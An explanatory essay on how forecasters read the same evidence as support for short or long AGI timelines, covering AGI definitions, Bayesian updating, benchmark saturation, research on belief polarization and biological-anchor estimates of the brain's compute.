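# Evidence that is read as supporting both short and long AGI timelines

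## What a timeline forecast says and how evidence bears on it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The level people ask about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Published forecasts for AGI differ by decades, and forecasters who expect it early often cite the same facts as those who expect it late.

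In the autumn of 2026, for example, after AI systems had proved many open conjectures in mathematics, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that there was still very little evidence they could ask powerful questions or find deep new fields of study. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quoted Ord's sentence to make the opposite point, that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar award, without any such ability.

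### Which milestone

Ord and Patel at least had the same achievements in mind, but many disagreements over dates arise because people use "AGI" to mean different events. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can point to it from below, but once inside they cannot say when they entered. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued AI at the time already counted as AGI, though he sets the bar somewhat higher. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about existing systems while one dates AGI to 2026 and the other to 2040.

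Some definitions of AGI set numerical thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records at predicting world events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. Changing "every" to "most" would make the forecast date earlier without any new evidence about AI.

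*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds the four-part definition of AGI used by the forecasting website Metaculus both too strict and too lax. The definition requires general robotic skill, where progress lags, but not the ability to work independently for long stretches or to have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

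The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the dates were decades later. As 80,000 Hours points out, an occupation is just a set of tasks, so the researchers' beliefs about AI don't easily explain the gap. Perhaps some of them pictured jobs that people would keep for themselves, such as the priesthood, or perhaps they answered without much thought.

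Forecasters who watch the AI companies closely tend to divide progress toward AGI into stages. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, starts with the Automated Coder, which is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next stage is the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would choose a staff of AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last stage is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is the closest of the three to AGI. A forecaster can expect the first stage in 2027 and the last in 2040 without contradiction if the last depends on something that the first does not.

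Other people forecast when AI will have particular consequences rather than particular capabilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists several such timelines, including the time until AI has some effect on the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### A spread of dates

A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster divides 100% of her belief among the possible years, with some left for "never". People often summarize the distribution by its median, the date by which she thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, or its mode, the single most likely year.

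For AI, the most likely year and the median year differ because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late. Ord's example is a forecast for top-expert-level AI that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates closer. The most likely year in that forecast was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the AI would exist by then, and his median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

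"We could have this within three years" and "it will probably take longer than three years" were both true on Kokotajlo's numbers. People who worry about catastrophe tend to stress the first statement, while more cautious people stress the second. Ord thinks a substantial part of the public disagreement comes from this difference in emphasis, and some of it surely does.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI overtaking people, is the best-known case of people confusing a forecast's mode with its median. When the forecasters published it, their most likely year for AGI (the mode) was 2027, but their medians were somewhat later, and they added a note in November 2025 to clarify this. They thought it more likely than not that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2027, so its absence on 1 January 2028 would not refute their forecast.

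Some forecast dates also depend on conditions. The AI Futures Project forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The expert panel's median year is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without these conditions, both sets of dates would be later.

### Who expects what in late 2026

The earliest dates come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast. They think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, sees a one-in-three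 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

The Metaculus forecasters have a later median, 2033 as of February 2026. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. The expert panel's median is 2050. Hardly any two of these forecasts concern the same milestone, so the dates differ partly because the definitions do.

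In current debates about AGI, "short" timelines mean roughly by 2030 and "long" ones mean 2040 or later. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes an older usage in the first post of her Substack newsletter. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued for a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, and people with long ones replied that nothing suggested it would come in the next 30. Even a chance of just over 10% by 2036 was defended at length, in a 2016 post of 8,500 words.

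Individual forecasts moved with the labels. In *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra recalled that her 2020 report gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, and said she had since shortened that timeline considerably. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, now thinks in terms of months rather than years. The Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020 and has fallen since, but in the year to February 2026 the median date moved later by two years.

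Erdil's median is 14 years off, which would have counted as a short timeline in 2020. It therefore helps to check which years an older argument against "short timelines" refers to. One reader of Toner's post objected that this drift in usage had happened only in tech circles, and described a roomful of computational physicists who laughed at the suggestion that AI might soon replace them.

### How evidence moves a forecast

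Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a forecaster gave her hypothesis against a rival before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if her hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

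In November 2026, a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, moved many forecasts. After three months inside the AI company Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. In an example with invented figures, a forecaster had given a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. She now judges that such a finding had a 60% chance of appearing if the milestone will arrive by then, and a 20% chance if it will not. Multiplying her prior odds by the likelihood ratio, 60 ÷ 20 = 3, gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

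The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio. If she had thought the finding 60% likely under both hypotheses, the ratio would have been 1 and her forecast should not have changed, however dramatic the news. To update a full timeline instead of two hypotheses, she treats each year as a separate hypothesis, multiplies the probability she had given it by the probability of the finding if AGI arrives that year, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

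One observation can have different likelihood ratios for different milestones. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes this point in criticizing the reaction to METR's finding, which he had at first largely endorsed. The finding concerns the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this automation may come soon but expect a delay afterwards, when AI has to master fields where data are slow to collect. Tadepalli argues that the finding has no bearing on whether that delay exists, which in Bayes' rule means a likelihood ratio of 1.

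The two probabilities in the ratio are also hard to estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain about it. Outsiders have not seen that evidence, so they must guess the ratio from less information.

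### Requirement and rate

To judge how probable an observation is under a given date, a forecaster needs some picture of what brings AGI about. A very simple one lies behind a good many quantitative timelines. It counts the computation used to train an AI system in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and multiplies the total by the gain from better algorithms. The product is effective compute. If a new system uses ten times the FLOP of an old one, and better algorithms make each operation worth three, effective compute has grown thirtyfold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). AGI, on this picture, arrives when effective compute reaches some level, the requirement:

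years remaining = (requirement − present effective compute) ÷ growth per year

All the quantities on the right are in orders of magnitude. If growth is one a year, AGI is six years away with a gap of six and twelve years away with a gap of twelve. With the gap of six, doubling the growth rate brings AGI three years closer, while halving it delays AGI by six years, so errors in the growth rate do not cancel out. This is one reason timelines have long tails on the late side.

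The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update uses a similar model. It forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive by tracking coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift stood at 2, that the milestone requires an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That would put the milestone in the spring of 2028.

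The starting value is uncertain, however. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 produced an average uplift of 4, for which the same calculation gives autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, which comes from a METR study, gives spring 2030. Two people can therefore agree on the target and the growth rate but differ by more than two years in their forecasts, only because they disagree about how much AI helps programmers today.

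Forecasters dispute the whole approach, and some who use it have doubts too. The AI Futures Project concedes that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught". Its model also missed recently. In August, even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, but Lifland and colleagues then derived a factor of 1.7 from METR's estimates.

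A deeper objection is that the requirement may not be an amount of compute at all. If AGI depends on data from hospitals, factories and courtrooms, as the bottleneck view that Tadepalli describes would suggest, more FLOP will not close the gap on schedule. The growth rate could also change. AI that does AI research could raise it, perhaps steeply, through a software feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil says this loop is his main disagreement with Kokotajlo. He gives it a 10–20% chance of taking off within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

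## Why one fact can support two opposite forecasts

A fact can fit a hypothesis without supporting it, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967).

His hypothesis is that all crows are black. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random from our world, and it is a black crow.

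The chance of picking a black crow is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and about 1 in 1,000 in the second, where the hypothesis is false. Seeing a black crow therefore favours the second world by a likelihood ratio of about 10. A person who began at even odds should, after seeing one black crow, be about 91% sure that a white crow exists.

Good separates the bird's species from its colour. Picking a crow favours the second world by about 10 to 1, because crows are ten times as common there. Finding that the crow is black favours the first world, but only by 1.001 to 1, because all but one of the second world's 1,001 crows are black too. If someone had picked from the crows alone, only the colour would have mattered, and the same black crow would have been very weak evidence that all crows are black. So two people can rightly draw opposite conclusions from the same bird if they have different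 beliefs about how it was picked.

### A saturated benchmark

Forecasters face a similar problem when AI systems saturate a benchmark, meaning that they score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Call this observation E. Let S be the hypothesis that AGI comes soon, L the hypothesis that it comes late, and K the background assumption that the benchmark measures general ability. The table gives illustrative probabilities of E under S and under L, both when K is true and when it is false.

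| | AGI soon (S) | AGI late (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark measures general ability (K) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Benchmark does not (not-K) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The top row follows from what K means. If the test measures general ability, AI is more likely to have mastered it in a world where AGI is close. The bottom row reflects the possibility that AI companies are putting their effort into scores instead of general ability. That would saturate the test and also delay AGI, which makes E more likely if AGI is late. Without this possibility, a test that has little to do with general ability might saturate equally often in both worlds.

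An argument in Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* would support the higher figure. AI companies were relying on a supply chain of firms to build exercises that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't. Such training could produce high benchmark scores even while AGI was far off. However, an AI that is nearly general should do well on most tests, even narrow ones, so perhaps the 0.4 in the bottom row is too low.

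A forecaster who gives K a probability of k, whichever timeline is true, averages over the two rows:

P(E given S) = 0.8k + 0.4(1 − k)

P(E given L) = 0.4k + 0.6(1 − k)

If she distrusts the benchmark and sets k at 0.2, the results are 0.48 and 0.56, so she should lower her probability of AGI soon from 50% to 46%. If she trusts it and sets k at 0.8, the results are 0.72 and 0.44, so she should raise her probability from 50% to 62%. The direction flips when k is one third, where both results are 0.53 and saturation should not change her forecast.

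Two forecasters on either side of that point may agree on every number in the table and disagree only about K, whether the benchmark measures general ability. Both agree that their forecast should go to 67% if they learn that it does and to 40% if they learn that it doesn't.

A sceptic who says only that a test is meaningless has given a reason to ignore high scores, but not to treat them as evidence for long timelines. If both figures in the bottom row were 0.5, a forecaster with a low k would barely update, and never toward late AGI. To update in that direction, she needs a reason to think saturation is more likely when AGI is late, such as effort being diverted into raising scores.

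### Five sources of ambiguity

An unstated background assumption like K is one of at least five reasons people cite the same fact for opposite forecasts. Tsvi complains about such assumptions in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram, who had put the chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at roughly 50%. Tsvi thinks that the step from "AI can do many new tasks" to "AGI is coming soon" leaves out a premise, and he isn't sure which. It might be that AI is succeeding at more and more creative tasks and will continue to, or that AI doesn't need to be creative so long as it helps human researchers build an AI that is. These premises need different evidence, and a person can give up one and rely on the other without changing her forecast.

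Abram acknowledges that such premises strongly affect his own forecast. He says that over the past few years, his median forecast for the arrival of superintelligence has depended heavily on whom he talked with last. It was decades away if he had last talked with Tsvi and less than ten years away if he had last talked with Daniel Kokotajlo.

Other facts are ambiguous because people expect them on either view. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did, and the team behind *AI 2027* disagrees. Yet their joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., November 2025), predicts that existing benchmarks will saturate. Suppose one camp gave this a probability of 95% and the other 90%. When it happens, a forecaster who began at even odds between them should raise her probability that the first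 camp is right from 50% to 51%. If scores had stalled instead, which the camps gave 5% and 10%, she should have lowered it to 33%. Saturation is therefore much weaker evidence than a stall would have been. More research into the benchmark would not help her here, whereas a forecaster whose k is one third could learn a good deal from it.

An advance in AI can also change a forecaster's estimates of both the rate of progress and what AGI requires. TsviBT (2023) describes a "missing update" in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. When language models did impressive things, people rightly concluded that AI had become surprisingly general. He argues they should also have concluded that those things take less general intelligence than anyone had thought.

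In the simple model of years remaining, the two conclusions can cancel. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is six orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and growth is one order of magnitude a year. Then an advance raises growth to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. If she counts only the faster growth, her estimate falls from six years to four. But if the advance also persuades her that AGI needs three orders of magnitude more than she thought, the gap grows to nine and her estimate stays at six years. If it persuades her that AGI needs six more, her estimate rises to eight years even though growth is faster.

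*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares this to the yearly showreels of computer graphics, in which each new effect, such as realistic hair, made the previous year's work look cartoonish. People could not see what was missing until someone supplied it. Mateusz, a third participant in the debate between Tsvi and Abram, drew the pessimistic conclusion that AI will keep having flaws that nobody has yet described. Abram replied that people who build AI can fail and try again as often as they like, so they don't need to foresee every flaw. He accepts something like the missing update, which is one reason he splits his forecast between a short scenario and a long one. In the short scenario, today's models are like the first aeroplanes, and the abilities that people expected to come with fluent conversation will still arrive, only later than expected.

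Sometimes the two sides are forecasting different milestones, as Tadepalli pointed out about METR's finding. Another example is the 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Some of them took it as support for Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* suggests that they may have misunderstood the thesis, which depends more on how slowly people and organisations adopt AI than on what it can do. A weak model is evidence about when AI will reach a given ability, but hardly about how long a hospital will then take to use it.

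Finally, one side may cite the level AI has reached while the other cites the trend. Imagine that AI completes 20% of a set of office projects, up from 5% a year earlier. A person with long timelines will mention that it fails at four projects in five, and a person with short timelines will mention that its success rate has quadrupled. Each leaves out half of the evidence, but even a forecaster who uses both numbers has to decide how the success rate will change from here.

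Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that progress on the existing trend was fast but did not suggest very short timelines, and that the curve might either flatten fairly soon or become steeper than an exponential. It counted perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that had massively broken the trend: deep learning at scale and, less certainly, the large-scale pretraining that began with GPT-1. At that rate, the chance of another in any three-year period is about a quarter. METR's later finding about Anthropic suggests that the curve has since steepened, at least at that company.

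### How people read mixed evidence

The forecasters in the benchmark example apply Bayes' rule without error, but real people may not. For the best-known experiment on the subject, Lord, Ross and Lepper (*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, 1979) made up two studies, one indicating that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. They asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read both.

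Lord and colleagues reported that each group found the study that agreed with its view more convincing. After reading both studies, supporters said they believed in deterrence more strongly than before, and opponents said they believed in it less. Psychologists call it belief polarization when people with opposing beliefs see the same data and both become surer that they were right.

Lord and colleagues accepted that participants would doubt the study they disliked, just as anyone should be suspicious of a report that herbs cure cancer. But they objected to participants using evidence they had already judged unevenly to strengthen the belief that had made them judge it unevenly.

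Later experiments suggest that polarization is uncommon. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that reading mixed evidence does polarize people, but infrequently, and that some apparent cases are people with no firm opinion forming a moderate one. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, randomly assigning the evidence each person saw. They estimated 24 effects on supporters and opponents, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence, though fewer than half of the 24 were statistically significant. In *Confronting core issues*, a language model wrote arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions, and polarization appeared only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

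These results are reassuring about people's willingness to change their minds, but they apply only partly to AI timelines. Guess and Coppock mostly used evidence that clearly favoured one side, such as a graph in which crime falls after a state adopts the death penalty. By contrast, people disagree about whether a saturated benchmark supports short or long timelines.

### When opposite updates are rational

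Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that belief polarization sometimes follows from Bayes' rule. Benoît and Dubra (2016) also argued in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people can polarize without any bias in how they weigh evidence. For decades, many psychologists had treated belief polarization as irrational by definition.

Jern and colleagues begin with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so they reasonably reach opposite conclusions about which player is better.

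If two people agree on how likely the data are under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule must move them in the same direction, however far apart they began. They can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about some further factor that affects the data other than through the hypothesis. In the chess game that factor is who has the white pieces, and in the benchmark example it is K.

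If two forecasters agree on what a piece of evidence means, it also cannot lead one to shorten her timeline and the other to lengthen his so that they meet in the middle. Most people would consider that outcome very reasonable, but it requires just as much hidden disagreement about the evidence as moving further apart does.

Jern and colleagues then built a model in which the 1979 participants could have been rational. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob is 80% confident that it does not. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree with them. Both assume that if the experts are right, nine studies in ten will support the truth, but if they are wrong, their bias will make studies come out either way equally often. A pair of conflicting studies therefore suggests that the experts are wrong. Since Alice and Bob each think the experts probably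 disagree with them, both become more confident. Alice's probability of deterrence rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

The model shows only that the participants could have been rational, since nobody asked them what they thought about experts. Jern and colleagues therefore ran their own online experiment with 417 people, in which they controlled the background beliefs. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, which made one class of disease more likely than the other. Then they saw two medical tests that contradicted each other. For one group, the test that agreed with the more likely class pointed to a common disease and the opposing test pointed to a rare one, so the rational response was to discount the opposing test and become more certain. For another group, the rational response was to become less certain.

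The results partly supported the theory. Background beliefs clearly influenced how people read the tests, but many participants still gave the wrong response. The experimenters also asked some participants which test was more likely to be accurate. In that group, 43% of those who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% in a control group. Of those who should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% in the control group.

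Forecasts of AGI timelines can diverge in the same way. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI soon a 60% chance and trusts the benchmark (k = 0.8), while another gives it 40% and distrusts the benchmark (k = 0.2). When the benchmark saturates, the first should move to 71% and the second to 36%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 35, even though both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

### Whether this excuses any reading

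Bayes' rule forbids some ways of responding to evidence, even if a forecaster can always find a background assumption that makes her reading of any one fact rational. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who suspects that a roulette wheel favours red, and who becomes surer of it whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of background assumptions can justify this, because if one outcome raises the probability of a hypothesis, some other outcome has to lower it.

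The forecaster who distrusts the benchmark can apply this test to herself. Saturation lowered her forecast from 50% to 46%. By the same numbers, stalled scores should have raised it to 54%, since they would suggest that companies weren't diverting effort into the benchmark. If she would have taken a stall as proof that AI progress had stopped, she is reasoning like the gambler. The same test applies in the other direction to a forecaster with k at 0.8, who should go from 50% down to 33% after a stall.

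This requirement also limits polarization. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current opinion must equal her best estimate of her future rational opinion. So whatever her background beliefs, she can't rationally predict which way her view will move. Someone who is sure that next year's AI news will shorten her timeline should shorten it now. Dorst thinks people can sometimes polarize predictably and still be rational, so he rejects the standard assumptions. Forecasters who defend their readings with Bayes' rule can't do the same, because their defense depends on those assumptions.

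A harder case is the forecaster who trusts a benchmark until AI does well on it, then decides that it never measured much. Critics call this moving the goalposts, but some of it is consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose she gives AGI soon a 10% chance and sets k at 0.8. She is surprised when AI saturates the benchmark, and one explanation is that the test was worse than she thought, so her trust in it should fall from 80% to 75%. But her probability of AGI soon should also rise, from 10% to 15%, so she can't blame the test for the whole surprise and leave her timeline unchanged.

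The objection does hold for a single update seen on its own. An outsider who hears only that a forecaster lengthened her timeline after a benchmark saturated cannot know whether she had a low k all along or picked one afterward to protect her forecast. To find out, he would need to know what she would have concluded if the scores had stalled, and she can answer that honestly only if she thought about it before the results came in.

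## Estimates of the brain's computing power

The human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so forecasters have long used it to guess how much computation AGI would need, a guess they call a biological anchor. The earliest anchors compared computers' operations per second with the brain's, and they led to very different dates for AGI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000, and each expected AGI in the late 2020s.

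In 2020, two researchers at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) applied the method in far more detail. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power, and Ajeya Cotra used his work to forecast AI. They wrote down their assumptions before the current AI boom, so we can now see which ones were right.

### From neurons to operations

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asks how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. He compares the problem to planning a bridge with only one old bridge to look at. Counting its bricks tells you how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

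His main method counts the signals between brain cells:

- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses.
- Each neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, between once a second and once every ten seconds.
- Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.
- A computer needs perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one such arrival.

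Carlsmith estimates that processing the signals that cross the brain's synapses takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He budgets another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining when it fires, which comes to the same range for 10¹¹ neurons. He thinks this range probably covers learning as well, and that the brain's other signals add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

Every number in this chain is open to dispute. Carlsmith mentions a detailed neural-network model of a single neuron that could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and redundant, and evolution had to build the brain from living cells that run on little energy, so an engineer might do the same work with less computation. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing, though he notes that showing an amount is enough is generally easier than showing it is necessary.

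A second method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up the computation required. Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second. Scaling that up by brain size, a factor of a thousand to a million, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computation, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, so estimates based on the retina span eight orders of magnitude.

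Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is under 10%. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts, but he warns that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures.

Computers had already reached this range by 2020, when a $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten of them, for $100,000, would have matched Carlsmith's central estimate. Nobody had AGI because nobody had the software. In machine learning, software comes from training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

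### Cotra's six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives six estimates of the total FLOP needed to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The lowest of Cotra's estimates, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra doubted that AI could learn as efficiently as a child. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading. She therefore multiplied the figure by a thousand, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary, and a later adjustment raised it to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

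Three neural-network anchors assume a system somewhat bigger than a brain, running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, that learns the way existing AI does. The total then depends on the horizon, which is how long the system must act before it gets useful feedback:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

A language model gets immediate feedback on each word it predicts, but a system learning to run year-long projects might have to wait a year for feedback. Cotra's short, medium and long horizons for this delay have medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year, respectively. Her median estimate for the short horizon is 10³¹ FLOP, or about 30 trillion rounds of feedback. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

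The genome anchor keeps a long horizon but assumes that the system has only about 750 million adjustable numbers, one for each byte in the human genome. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about the same size. By the same logic, someone could have trained an AI with a mouse-sized brain to learn new video games quickly for about $2 million, and no one had done so.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Cotra assumes an average population of 10²¹ creatures, each with the computing power of a tiny worm, about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought AI would probably need much less. Training AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken less computation than this estimate assigns to one second of evolution.

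Cotra then gave each anchor a weight, the probability that it best describes the true requirement.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

She acknowledges that the weights are judgments. Each anchor is also a wide distribution, so the combined estimate of the requirement spans well over ten orders of magnitude.

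Cotra turned her estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI into dates by forecasting how much computation companies could afford over time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists her assumptions. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double about every two years until 2040 before growing more slowly. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of her distribution of computation requirements that companies could pay for by then. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors* that this probability was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own overall median was 2050.

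### How close training runs have come

As of mid-2026, the largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is 500 times the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime, but it is well below every anchor in the table.

This comparison understates how close Grok 4 came to the anchors, because they assume 2020 algorithms. Alexander's later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), uses an Epoch estimate that better algorithms make each FLOP about three times as useful every year. Over the five years to Grok 4's release in 2025, those gains multiply to about 240. The table below shows how many orders of magnitude remained, with and without this adjustment.

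| Anchor | Gap in raw FLOP | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1.3 | passed by 1.1 |
| Short horizon | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Genome | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Medium horizon | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Long horizon | 11.3 | 8.9 |
| Evolution | 14.3 | 11.9 |

Epoch finds that the raw computation in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both trends continued after Grok 4, the biggest runs at the end of 2026 would be within about a factor of two of the short-horizon anchor. This is an extrapolation, and the true figure could easily be several times lower.

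New data centers alone will not reach the higher anchors. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common estimate, the site could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in a little over two months but would need almost two centuries to perform 10³¹. Anyone who thinks AI will soon pass the short-horizon anchor is relying heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress, which is much harder to measure than the number of chips in a data center.

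### Hardware no longer the obstacle, or something else missing

People with short timelines take these numbers to mean that hardware no longer prevents AGI. Computers can run a system that uses as much computation as a brain, and training runs have used more computation than a child's brain does while growing up. On this view, only the right software is missing, and someone could find it in any year.

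People with long timelines can argue from the same numbers. A child becomes an intelligent adult using about 10²⁴ FLOP. If AI companies have used hundreds of times as much and still don't have AGI, they lack something other than computation.

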